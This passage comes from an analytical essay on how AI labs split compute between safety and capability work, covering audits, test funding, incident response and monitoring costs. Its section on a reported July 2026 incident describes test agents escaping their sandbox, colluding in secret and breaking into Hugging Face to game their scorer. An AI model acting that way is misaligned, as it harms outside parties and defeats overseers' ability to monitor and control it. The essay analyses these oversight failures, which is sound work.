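Under both readings the promise was for a fixed amount, because it referred to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, and the company used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year after, 20 units a year for safety would fall from 20% of the total in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth. Five units a year would fall from 5% to 0.6%. A lab growing this fast could keep such a promise while safety's share of its compute shrank every year.

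### How auditors could check

Nobody outside OpenAI could check its promise, and nobody has yet audited Anthropic's 6%. Park notes that checking Anthropic's figure would require the company to publish its category definitions along with the numbers, and someone to rerun its classifier on a random sample of the work. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor such figures, with about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have.

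In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that all leading AI companies regularly report how they use their compute and have third-party auditors verify the reports. His main aim is to slow AI progress, and a slowdown is difficult to enforce if companies can do forbidden research on unmonitored chips. The same reports would also show what share of a lab's compute goes to safety. Dean and Larsen describe how the system could work.

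The company would start by logging every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log would record who owns it, which chips it used and for how long, what code and data it used, and which other jobs or AI agents it started. When a model answers a customer, the log would record the account, the model, the amount of text, and whether the result feeds into training, since customer conversations can also be used as training data.

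Next, the company would add everything up and classify it. Labs use many types of chip, so the company would convert the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The conversion can change the safety share. Suppose safety research gets 10 hours on H100s while capability research gets 90 hours on newer chips that are 2.5 times as powerful. Safety research then gets 10% of the hours but 4.3% of the computing power.

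AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the research jobs into capability and non-capability work. Anything that improves capabilities would count as capability work, even if it also helps safety. The company would separately estimate how much compute was idle, including spare chips and new equipment that it hadn't switched on yet.

The company would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods and an estimate of its error rate. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 non-capability projects, weighted by the compute they used, so that readers could check the labels. If a tenth of the compute labelled non-capability went to capability research, a sample of 30 would contain at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If only a fiftieth was mislabelled, the chance would drop to about 45%. Readers would still have to recognise the mislabelled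 project from the company's description.

Dean and Larsen want companies to include these reports in documents that carry penalties for false statements. They would start with the safety frameworks that the California law SB 53 requires from large AI developers, and later move to documents with more serious liability, such as financial disclosures.

Finally, auditors would check the report. Lifland divides their job into confirming that the company used its known compute as it claims, and making sure that it has no hidden compute. Otherwise, a company might report honestly on its own data centres while running secret experiments on somebody else's chips.

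Dean and Larsen admit that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of a company's compute, an audit could show that capability research takes roughly two thirds of the total, as in their example, but not that non-capability research takes 4%, because the possible error is larger than that share. The system would then be much better at enforcing a ceiling on capability research than at proving that a lab had met a small minimum for safety.

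Companies will also want to keep some details from competitors. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR had the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether the findings depended on it. An auditor of compute could work on similar terms and still publish the few percentages that matter here.

### Is 6% too little?

The best way to divide compute depends on what the next unit would achieve in each use, so even a perfectly audited figure for safety's share would not show whether that share is too small. A lab might give safety 6% of its compute because its safety researchers have run out of useful experiments, or because managers keep turning down their requests for chips.

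Leike's complaint points to refused requests at OpenAI, but this is fairly weak evidence by itself because capability teams also get refused when a company is short of compute. Stronger evidence would compare the best safety project the lab turned down with the least valuable capability project it approved. A compute disclosure can't provide this comparison because job logs include only jobs that ran.

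Changes in the share are also ambiguous. If a lab triples its research compute while the safety share falls from 10% to 6%, safety research gets 80% more compute. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much more dangerous the lab's models have become.

The 6% is more useful for estimating how much extra safety work would slow capability research. If Anthropic doubled safety's share of its research compute to 12%, capability research's share would fall from 94% to 88%. Tadepalli's formula, with its exponent of 0.45, implies that this cut in compute would slow capability research by about 3% if the amount of labour stayed the same. The slowdown would be larger if the company also had to move researchers, and smaller if some of the new safety work made its models more capable. Still, doubling safety compute would be worth a 3% slowdown, provided the safety teams had something worthwhile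 to do with it.

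## Are evaluation and incident response underfunded?

Safety's share of a lab's compute is a poor guide to how well the lab tests its models or could handle an emergency. A lab could match Anthropic's 6% share and have either an excellent incident response team or a poor one, so evaluation and incident response each need their own test for underfunding. Evaluation produces information, much of which rival labs, regulators and customers can use without paying. Incident response is capacity that a lab holds for rare events.

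### Who pays for a good test?

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) applies the theory of public goods to AI tests. It treats a test score as the AI model's true quality plus a systematic bias and random noise, with less noise the more valid the test is. A question adds to validity only if it is about as hard as the best models can manage, because questions that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, can't be used to tell them apart. Questions also lose their value when they leak into training data or developers train for the test's format.

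Tests become less useful as models improve. Models beat the human score on SuperGLUE, a language test, within eighteen months of its introduction. Replacement questions have to be harder, and few experts can write them. Esposito and Zhang examine what such experts cost, using data from micro1, a platform that hires professionals to train and test AI. Workers' premium over their main job's hourly pay was about 28 percentage points higher on the hardest quarter of tasks than on the easiest quarter.

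The argument for underinvestment is that private producers of valid tests capture only part of the tests' value to society. If V is that value and C is the cost of producing the tests, a social planner would choose the spending that maximises V − C. A private producer that captures a fraction α of the value maximises αV − C instead, so it stops spending sooner.

A producer who captures only a fraction of the value of its tests can spend an even smaller fraction of the best amount for society. Suppose, as an invented example, that spending I million dollars on tests creates 20√I million dollars of value. Society does best by spending $100 million, which creates $200 million of value. A producer who captures a quarter of the value spends only $6.25 million, a sixteenth of the best amount. Society's net gain then falls from $100 million to about $44 million.

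This result follows almost immediately from the assumption that α is less than one, and Esposito and Zhang don't measure α. Their pay data suggest that good questions are expensive, but not that people write too few of them. The fraction α probably varies a lot between tests. A lab captures much of the benefit of testing its own model before release, because it learns which safeguards the model needs. It captures little of the benefit of building a public test for a dangerous ability, and may even lose out if its own model does badly.

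The paper also calls a shared test a public good. This fits poorly with its account of how tests wear out, since every developer who trains for a test makes it less informative for everyone else. In this respect, a test is more like a shared resource that use can deplete, such as a fishery. Esposito and Zhang propose keeping the live questions secret, publishing the methods, and funding the work with public or quasi-public money.

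The need for independent testers makes the funding problem worse. Labs have a reason to steer tests towards their own strengths, so testers are less credible if they depend on lab money and need another source of funding if they refuse it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release and to support independent assessments. The request fits the public-goods argument, though any company would also have a financial interest in someone else paying for this work.

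### A team that is idle most of the year

Incident response has a different problem. In a hypothetical case, a lab has two serious incidents a year, and each does $10 million of harm an hour until someone contains it. Containment takes 48 hours without a dedicated team and 12 hours with one, so the team prevents 72 hours of harm a year, which is worth $720 million to society. If the team costs $300 million a year, the net benefit to society is $420 million.

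Now suppose the lab bears only a quarter of the harm and outsiders bear the rest. The team saves the lab $180 million, so the lab won't pay $300 million for it.

The team spends 24 hours a year containing incidents, or about 0.3% of the time. If incidents happen at random, about one year in seven will have none. Average use is a poor way to judge whether to keep the team, as it would be for a fire station. The team's right size depends on how often incidents happen and how much harm a faster response prevents.

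With these numbers, the team's benefit to society covers its cost if the lab expects at least 0.83 incidents a year, or five every six years. The lab will want the team only if it expects more than 3.3 a year. Between those rates, the lab has no financial reason to fund the team, even though it would be worth funding for society as a whole.

Outsiders can't easily tell where real labs fall because they have no complete count of incidents. METR has documented dozens across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers examine the causes of the worst ones. A good log would also help a lab decide how large a team it needs.

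The example assumes that harm builds up at a steady rate. If most of the damage happens in the first hour, a team that arrives at hour 12 instead of hour 48 prevents little of it, and the money would be better spent on prevention. A fast team also can't help if nobody notices the incident.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The main problem was noticing this. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on work for METR, is the main outside account. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the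 test was scored, so that they could fool the scorer. OpenAI hadn't implemented the check they were worried about.

The quality of the test was part of the problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident came from that group. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. In Esposito and Zhang's model, an impossible task just adds nothing to a test's validity, but here it also gave agents a reason to cheat. Checking every task takes a lot of expert time and benefits every lab that uses the test, so Esposito and Zhang's argument implies that people will neglect work like this.

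In its technical report, OpenAI gives its account of what it noticed and when. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between July 11 and July 13.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of incident response still didn't know about the message board in early July |
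| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the research network, and staff traced it to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security alert flagged suspicious internal activity | Investigated and began stopping the tests |
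| July 20 | Evidence linked the agents to the Hugging Face break-in | Told Hugging Face, began containment, and went public the next day |

Hugging Face had noticed the break-in first. It disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI found out that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

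After the alert on July 19, OpenAI took about a day to make the connection and another to announce it. That is fairly quick, but the worst of the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days. Even a team that could contain any incident within an hour of an alert would have done almost nothing to help Hugging Face, although it might have limited the damage to OpenAI's own systems, which the agents were still attacking.

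Acting on the June alert or the July 5 discovery would have helped far more. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response."

OpenAI missed those signals partly because it had spent too little. The company says the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. It had switched off some safeguards during testing to measure what the models could really do, but a monitor can raise an alarm without blocking anything. OpenAI already had methods that would have worked, but it hadn't paid to run them on this kind of test.

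The other failures look more like waste. In June, an OpenAI tool raised an alert and staff traced it to the right test, but OpenAI let the test continue. Another team had seen the crucial behaviour a month earlier, but the people who needed to know hadn't heard about it. A lab that fails to use warnings it already has is inside its production frontier, and a bigger safety budget would not by itself fix that.

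This part of the account comes only from OpenAI. The outside investigation focused on July 7 to 13 and did not cover the company's own investigation or its planned remedies. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site instead of the planned two. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to review, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

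### The pause and the 20% bill

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and attack them to find weaknesses. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. Constantin (2026) also reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that a new monitoring system for the riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute used by whatever it covers. OpenAI says it won't pass the added cost on to customers.

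That isn't the same as giving 20% of all compute to safety. For a lab whose research uses 100 units of compute before monitoring, the last column shows the monitor's share of the new total.

| Share of research covered | Compute for monitoring | Monitoring's share of the new total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 2% |
| 50% | 10 | 9.1% |
| 100% | 20 | 16.7% |

At this rate, a lab that monitored just under a third of its research would use 6% of its research compute on monitoring alone, as much as Anthropic estimates for all its safety work. Monitoring all of the research would leave 83% of that compute for the research itself. By Tadepalli's formula, this would slow software progress by about 8% if the amount of labour stayed the same.

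OpenAI has since widened its coverage. By November it was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The total cost of monitoring has probably risen too, unless the monitor has become cheaper to run.

The company has also changed how it handles incidents. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September, explains how the company will track, investigate and disclose unintended behaviour by its models. It came with six reports of such behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) note in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. That process could fix the failure of late May, when one team saw the problem but the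 leaders of incident response didn't hear about it. It should cost very little compared with monitoring.

OpenAI set out its current policy on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers incident response, disclosure, and safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Training now takes place without an internet connection and stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. During research, staff can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

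The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order. In the summer, nearly all the delay came before then, and on June 27 the staff on call looked at the evidence and chose not to give the order. The automatic stop is probably the more valuable change, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising what an alert means.

### Fifty transcripts a week

According to Anthropic's figures from August 2026, the company had about 30,000 AI agents running at once. Its automated systems flagged about 100,000 transcripts of their work a week, and about 50 of those reached a person.

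So people saw one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts, or about seven a day. The filter could be excellent, sparing staff from reading thousands of false alarms, or it could have been set to match the number of people available to read.

Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how many serious cases the filter discards. Suppose that in one week 60 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts are serious, and the filter passes on 45 of them along with 5 false alarms. People read 50 transcripts and miss 15 serious cases. Suppose that in another week only 10 of the 100,000 are serious, and the filter passes on all 10 along with 40 false alarms. People again read 50 transcripts but miss no serious cases. Anthropic's published numbers would be the same in both weeks.

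Sampling the discarded transcripts would be of limited help. If staff read 3,000 of them at random and found nothing serious, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand was serious. That still allows for up to 100 missed cases a week, twice the number of transcripts people read now. Reading the sample would also take staff 60 weeks at their current pace. Planting fake incidents among the transcripts would take less work and show how many the filter catches, at least for the kinds of incident staff can imagine in advance.

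The figures also leave out how long a transcript waits before someone reads it, whether the reader can stop the agents involved, and how many dangerous transcripts the systems never flag. OpenAI's June alert reached people who investigated it correctly up to the point of deciding what to do, which would have counted as a success by the measures Anthropic published.

In August Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down the way OpenAI had. Perhaps its monitoring was already good enough, but these numbers don't show whether it was.

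### Letting outsiders in

Outside assessors could answer some of these questions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organisations whose staff will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The agreements cover the scope of the work, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and publication.

Transluce, one of the assessors, describes its part in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks, its staff will review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations to judge how well they detect behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend). Transluce plans to share its findings with the public. Esposito and Zhang expect private producers to neglect this kind of investment in validity.

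OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers who worry that the pilot falls far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that OpenAI hasn't kept the promise, but welcomes the programme because the assessors are credible and nobody forced the company to invite them.

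The dispute is about access, which more money can't fix. A government or foundation could pay for as many assessors as it liked, but unless a law compels disclosure, only the lab can give them access. Evaluation can therefore fall short of what society needs even when it is well funded.

Dependence on a lab's goodwill can also affect what assessors write. Wijk and colleagues say they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting choices, though they stand by their conclusions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include a request for time to fix problems before publication. That is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit, but for other findings it delays information that rival labs and regulators could use.

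### Learning, or paying only after harm?

A favourable reading of these events is that labs respond well once they understand a risk. OpenAI went public two days after the alert, brought in outside investigators, paused its training and accepted a large monitoring bill. Constantin reports that the pause had a second reason besides the break-in. On August 7, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk under its own rules. Here an evaluation led a lab to slow down before the model had hurt anyone. But the result came less than three weeks after OpenAI had admitted to the break-in, so it is hard to say whether the company would have paused if the break-in hadn't happened.

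The less favourable reading is that labs fund safety work only after someone is harmed. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble since May. On July 5 it discovered that an intruder had taken over part of its infrastructure, and two days later it restarted the tests. The long pause came only after the agents had attacked another company and the public knew about it.

I think OpenAI spent too little on monitoring its internal tests before July. As soon as it understood the risk, it decided the extra compute was worth paying for, and by then it had already had clues for two months.

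Whether it now values safety any differently is much less clear, because it could make the same purchases after only raising its estimate of the risk. In the invented case, a lab that expects two incidents a year won't pay for the response team. After a bad summer, it might expect four. The team would then save the lab $360 million a year, more than the $300 million cost, so the lab would fund it. The lab's estimate of the risk would be more accurate, but it would still ignore three quarters of the harm.

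If the lab's estimate drifted back to two incidents a year after a few quiet years, the lab would close the team, even though the team would still save society more than twice what it cost. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* raised the question of whether OpenAI's emergency safeguards would become permanent requirements. By November, OpenAI had expanded its monitoring but was still answering questions about what happened in July.

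## Are safety and capability two separate products?

Some safety work also makes models more capable, so safety and capability are only partly separate products. The worked example treated them as fully separate, with each unit of compute going to one or the other, so more safety always meant less capability. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) makes a similar assumption in an economic model of a lab, where each unit of compute goes to only one of capability research, safety research and customers. Gan acknowledges that real safety research can advance capability and that the two are hard to tell apart.

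How much this matters depends on the kind of safety work. Some of it makes a model more useful, some doesn't affect its usefulness, and some makes it less useful or takes extra time.

### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known safety work that made models more useful. After its first stage of training, a language model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. To correct this, people compare pairs of the model's replies and pick the better reply in each pair. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first model so that its replies get high scores from the second.

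Researchers first presented this as an alignment method. *Defining alignment research* (Ngo, 2024) argues that it made models more obedient but also better at carrying out tasks coherently. A contributor to *Alignment and capabilities*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, has the same "loose impression", and *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a personal page aimed partly at capability researchers, calls it the most prominent case of alignment work that also improves capabilities. None of these sources measures the gain, but a chatbot that ignored its users' instructions would be unlikely to sell well.

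Ngo expects other alignment methods to advance capabilities too. Tools that help people find mistakes in a model's answers can catch misbehaviour, but they can also clean up training data. He cites a paper in which AI critic models found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that had been rated "flawless". Interpretability research may also help developers get more capable behaviour from a model. The research institute MIRI kept some of its theoretical work on agents secret because it thought the work could advance capabilities.

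### Checking conversations afterwards

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a safety method that probably leaves a model's usefulness unchanged. After each of Claude's replies, Anthropic's system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. The assessment doesn't change the reply the customer gets. It takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more words.

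On Claude Fable 5, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false-positive rate. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, which also makes mistakes.

Customers are unaffected only if Anthropic handles the flags carefully. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is harmful. Out of a million conversations, the method would flag 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so 93% of its flags would be false alarms. Suspending every flagged account would drive away many innocent customers. Anthropic can avoid losing most of them by sending the most urgent conversations to human reviewers, which is the purpose of the priority score.

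### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Some safeguards make a lab use its inputs less efficiently. Dean and Larsen give the example of avoiding "neuralese", a way for a model to reason in long lists of numbers instead of words. Words carry less information than the numbers a model uses internally, so a model that has to reason in words may be less capable. But people can read the words, and a monitor may spot a plan to cheat before the model acts on it. Dean and Larsen don't estimate how much capability a lab would give up by avoiding neuralese, and it would give up none if neuralese turned out to work no better than words.

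OpenAI lost time instead when it paused training in August. But safety work can also save time. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If a steadier pace avoided such setbacks, it might not slow progress at all.

A rough calculation makes this plausible. Doubling Anthropic's safety compute would slow capability research by roughly 3%, or about 11 days a year. If the extra safety work prevented one full two-week stoppage a year, capability research would be slightly faster overall. OpenAI's pause affected only some of its training, though, so preventing one like it would save less than two weeks of research. Parrack also doesn't show how many of OpenAI's setbacks more caution would have prevented.

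### A frontier that rises before it falls

Economists call it joint production when one process yields two goods. A sheep gives wool and meat, so a farmer who raises more sheep gets more of each.

Adding joint production to the worked example takes one change. Suppose each unit of safety also adds a quarter of a unit of capability, so that

C = 10√x + 0.25S and S = 10√s, with x + s = 100.

As before, society values a unit of safety at half a unit of capability.

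| Compute for safety | Capability | Safety | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 102.5 | 14.1 | 109.6 |
| 5.9 | 103.1 | 24.3 | 115.2 |
| 20 | 100.6 | 44.7 | 123.0 |
| 36 | 95 | 60 | 125 |
| 50 | 88.4 | 70.7 | 123.7 |

Producing one more unit of safety lowers the output of capability research by √(s/x) units but adds 0.25 units of capability. While safety has little compute, the gain is larger than the loss. Capability peaks at 5.9 units of safety compute, where the gain equals the loss, and falls after that.

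A lab that gives safety less than 5.9 units could produce more of both safety and capability, so it is inside its production frontier and productively inefficient, even if it keeps every chip busy. Nobody has to persuade such a lab to care about safety, because even a manager who wanted only the most capable model would give safety more units. According to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, companies want aligned systems "because they are more useful". The lab and society start to disagree about the mix only beyond 5.9 units, where more safety means less capability.

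The peak is also the same mix that the lab chose in the original example. In that example, the lab got no capability from safety work but valued each unit of safety at a quarter of a unit of capability. Here the lab places no value on safety and still gives it 5.9% of its compute. An outsider who knew only this share could not tell whether the lab cares somewhat about safety or only about capability.

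Society's best mix is now 36 units of safety compute, up from 20, because every unit of safety also adds some capability. This assumes that the capability bonus never runs out. A profit-seeking lab will start with the safety projects that improve its models most, so the projects it leaves undone would probably improve them less. If the bonus stopped at the peak, the best mix would go back to 20 units and society's loss from the lab's choice would be 2.7, as in the original example. So joint production may explain much of the safety work that labs already do without changing how much more they should do.

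Whether safety and capability are separate products also matters to outside funders of safety work. If a foundation pays for work that a lab would have done anyway, the lab can spend the savings on capability research.

### When in doubt, count it as capability

Work that serves both purposes makes a lab's safety share hard to measure. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition of these activities to support legal or voluntary limits on the compute that companies use to improve AI capabilities. They want a limit based on this definition to slow AI progress substantially, even if companies relabel their work to evade the limit. They also want reasonable experts to mostly agree on how to classify an activity.

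Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet these conditions. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower definition so that companies can use the rest of their compute to improve safety and to give outsiders access to models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. Their exemptions include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They suggest dropping either or both of these to simplify the definition if it proves too hard to apply.

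They would much rather count harmless work as capability work than miss real capability work, and they treat activities that use little compute as negligible. They also admit that the boundary is too fuzzy for any definition to determine whether a particular activity improves capabilities. Dean and Larsen, whose proposal came out the same day, show the same preference by counting all mixed-purpose work as capability work.

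This preference makes sense for enforcing a limit. In Dean and Larsen's example of a lab that has slowed down, capability research gets 19% of compute and non-capability research gets 11%. If 3 of those 11 points were misclassified capability work, the lab would be doing 16% more capability research than it reported. If 3 of the 19 points were misclassified safety work, the limit would be stricter than it looked, but AI would not advance faster.

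For measuring safety, the same rule gives a low figure. Take a lab that divides 100 units of research compute as follows.

| Work | Compute |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 80 |
| Safety work that makes models more useful | 12 |
| Safety work that leaves usefulness unchanged | 5 |
| Safety work that costs usefulness or time | 3 |

A fifth of this lab's research improves safety, but under Dean and Larsen's rule the lab would report only 8%. If its researchers discovered that a 2-unit safety project also improved training, the reported share would fall to 6%, even though the lab was doing the same work. Training on human feedback could have been reclassified in the same way, from safety when researchers proposed it to capability once it had produced better chatbots.

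A lab that wanted to report a high share of safety work might choose safety projects that don't make its models more capable over ones that do, even when the latter would reduce risk more.

Anthropic's 6% also leaves out mixed-purpose work, but that may make it more relevant to the dispute over the mix. It comes closer to measuring the safety work that a lab has no commercial reason to do.

### Better models, better safety research

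Capability can add to safety too. Zhang and colleagues find that self-assessment gets better as models improve, because the model that had the conversation also assesses it. More capable models could also help design safety experiments, write the code and check the results.

To see how this changes the frontier, suppose that safety research in the original example, without the bonus to capability, relies on the lab's own models, so that S = 10√s × C/100. Safety research then produces 40 units of safety with 20 units of compute, and 50, the most it can, with 50. With 90 units it produces only 30, because the lab's models are too weak to help much. The curve now turns back at the safety end, where a lab could get more of both products by doing more capability research.

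That is a weak justification for a share of 6%, which is far from that end of the curve. With 5.9 units of safety compute, moving a little more into safety still adds about nine tenths as much safety as it did in the original example.

A lab could also argue that it should build better models now and use them for safety research later. This plan works only if nothing goes badly wrong in the meantime. In Gan's model, safety knowledge reduces every later risk, so gaining it earlier reduces more risks. Delaying safety research also looks worse if AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, because safety would then fall further behind with each new model.

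More capable models also create more work for safety researchers. Zhang and colleagues note that improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy make each new model more useful to malicious users, so better detection may only keep up with misuse. A model's self-assessment is easiest to trust when the customer is the one misbehaving, because a model with a hidden goal might not report it honestly, however capable it is.

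### Is safety a quality of the model?

A more basic objection is that safety isn't a separate product. A customer gets one model with some amount of both capability and safety, just as someone who buys a car gets the brakes with it. Ngo similarly sees alignment and capability as primarily properties of AI systems, and he thinks that sorting research into those two categories causes confusion.

One of Ngo's reasons is that important research tends to have effects in many fields, often ones that nobody foresaw. Darwin studied barnacles and finches and arrived at principles that govern the evolution of all life. Researchers also disagree about which dangers are serious, so some see a project as valuable while others see it as useless or harmful. He also thinks most machine-learning research is neither alignment nor capability research, because it improves performance on narrow tasks and is unlikely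 to make AI more capable in general. Suppose a field has 5 alignment researchers, 25 capability researchers and 70 people working on narrow applications. Alignment researchers are then 5% of the field, but a sixth of the people working on alignment or general capabilities.

The objection changes what the axes of the production frontier stand for, but a lab still has to choose a point on it. A carmaker doesn't sell brakes separately, but it has to decide how many engineers will work on brakes and how many on the engine. A lab likewise has to divide its staff and compute between safety and capability work.

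Ngo gives a good reason to assign some researchers specifically to safety. Ideally, he writes, most software engineering would count as security work, because engineers would build security in from the start. In practice, secure systems take different skills and rarely get built unless security is some team's main priority. Similarly, most AI research tries to improve a model's average performance, whereas alignment researchers look for its worst behaviour, which may be very rare and appear mainly when the model expects nobody to notice. Developers face strong pressure to accept worse behaviour in rare cases in return for better average performance.

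Ngo therefore proposes to define alignment research by its approach, which is to focus on the worst case and on understanding a model's internal reasoning instead of just its behaviour. On this definition, training on human feedback falls somewhere between alignment and capability research. A lab could classify a project this way before knowing its results, which is impossible if the classification depends on the project's effects. But he concedes that where each field falls is subjective, so companies and auditors would still argue about the labels.

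The view of safety as a quality of the model also fits alignment research much better than other safety work. Evaluation and incident response are activities, not qualities of a model, and they need their own people and compute however well the lab builds safety into its models.

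## Why might a lab choose a different mix from the one society would choose?

A lab may spend less on safety than society would want because some of the harm from an unsafe model falls on other people, rivals can use safety knowledge they didn't pay for, and a lab that slows down may lose its market to one that doesn't. Customers, courts and the fear of a disaster also give it reasons to spend more. Economists have modelled all of these pressures, but almost none of the numbers in their models come from real labs.

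### A firm that counts only its own losses

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a company, such as a bank, that chooses how widely to use AI and how much to spend on security. A lab faces a similar choice when it decides how well to protect its own models.

If the company uses *a* units of AI and spends *d* on security, the chance of a breach through its AI is a/(a + d). A breach costs the company L. It wants to keep the sum of its expected loss and its security spending as low as possible:

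L × a/(a + d) + d

An extra unit of spending cuts the expected loss by La/(a + d)². The company stops spending when this saving falls to one, the cost of the unit, which happens when a + d = √(aL).

A social planner would also count the harm to everyone else. Choi writes this harm as *e* times the company's own loss, so the planner replaces L with (1 + e)L and stops later, at a + d = √(1 + e) × √(aL).

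Suppose the company uses 10 units of AI and would lose 40 in a breach. It spends 10 on security, and the chance of a breach is 50%. If outsiders would lose three times as much as the company (e = 3), the planner would spend 30, which would cut the chance to 25%. If the company's loss were 10 and e were still 3, the company would spend nothing and the planner would spend 10.

The planner would also use less AI. In Choi's illustration for financial services, outsiders lose as much as the company does (e = 1). Without any risk, the company would use 4 units of AI.

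| | Units of AI | Security spending per unit of AI | Total security spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's choice | 1.84 | 0.58 | 1.07 |
| Planner's choice | 0.53 | 1.24 | 0.65 |

Fear of its own losses more than halves the company's use of AI. The company spends more on security in total than the planner would, but it spreads that money over more than three times as much AI as the planner would use, so it is still too dangerous. By the same reasoning, a lab could have a bigger safety budget than society would choose and still do far too much capability research for that budget.

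The gap comes entirely from the assumption that a breach hurts outsiders in proportion to the company's own loss. Choi chose the values of e, which range from 0.3 for retail to 1.5 for healthcare, to illustrate the model and did not measure them. A lab's e probably varies a lot between incidents. A leak of customers' conversations could hurt the lab more than anyone else, whereas a model that helps a criminal attack a stranger may do the lab very little harm.

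### Paying for knowledge that everyone can use

Published safety knowledge is a public good, so a lab that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a new monitoring method would cost $30 million to develop and save each of five labs $10 million. It is worth developing because the labs would save $50 million in total, but no single lab would spend $30 million to save $10 million.

Labs may still be willing to publish methods they already have, because an accident at one lab can hurt the others, for example by turning the public against AI. Suppose each lab that adopts the method also saves every other lab $1 million. The inventor then gains $14 million by publishing the method and $10 million by keeping it secret, so it publishes. But $14 million is still less than the $30 million cost, so the lab would not have developed the method. Labs can therefore publish safety papers steadily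 and still do too little safety research. Evaluation has the same problem when rivals can use a test without paying.

The inventor could charge for the method instead. If each of the other four labs paid $8 million, the inventor would cover its costs and everyone would gain. Such a deal is hard to arrange, because the buyers can't judge a method before they see it, and once they have, they may not need to pay.

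Labs may be less willing to publish safety research that also improves their models, because it would help rivals catch up.

### Do markets reward safety?

Customers give labs a reason to care about safety. A bank doesn't want a chatbot that reveals other people's account details, and a software company doesn't want an agent that deletes its files. A lab whose models do these things can expect to lose business and may have trouble hiring.

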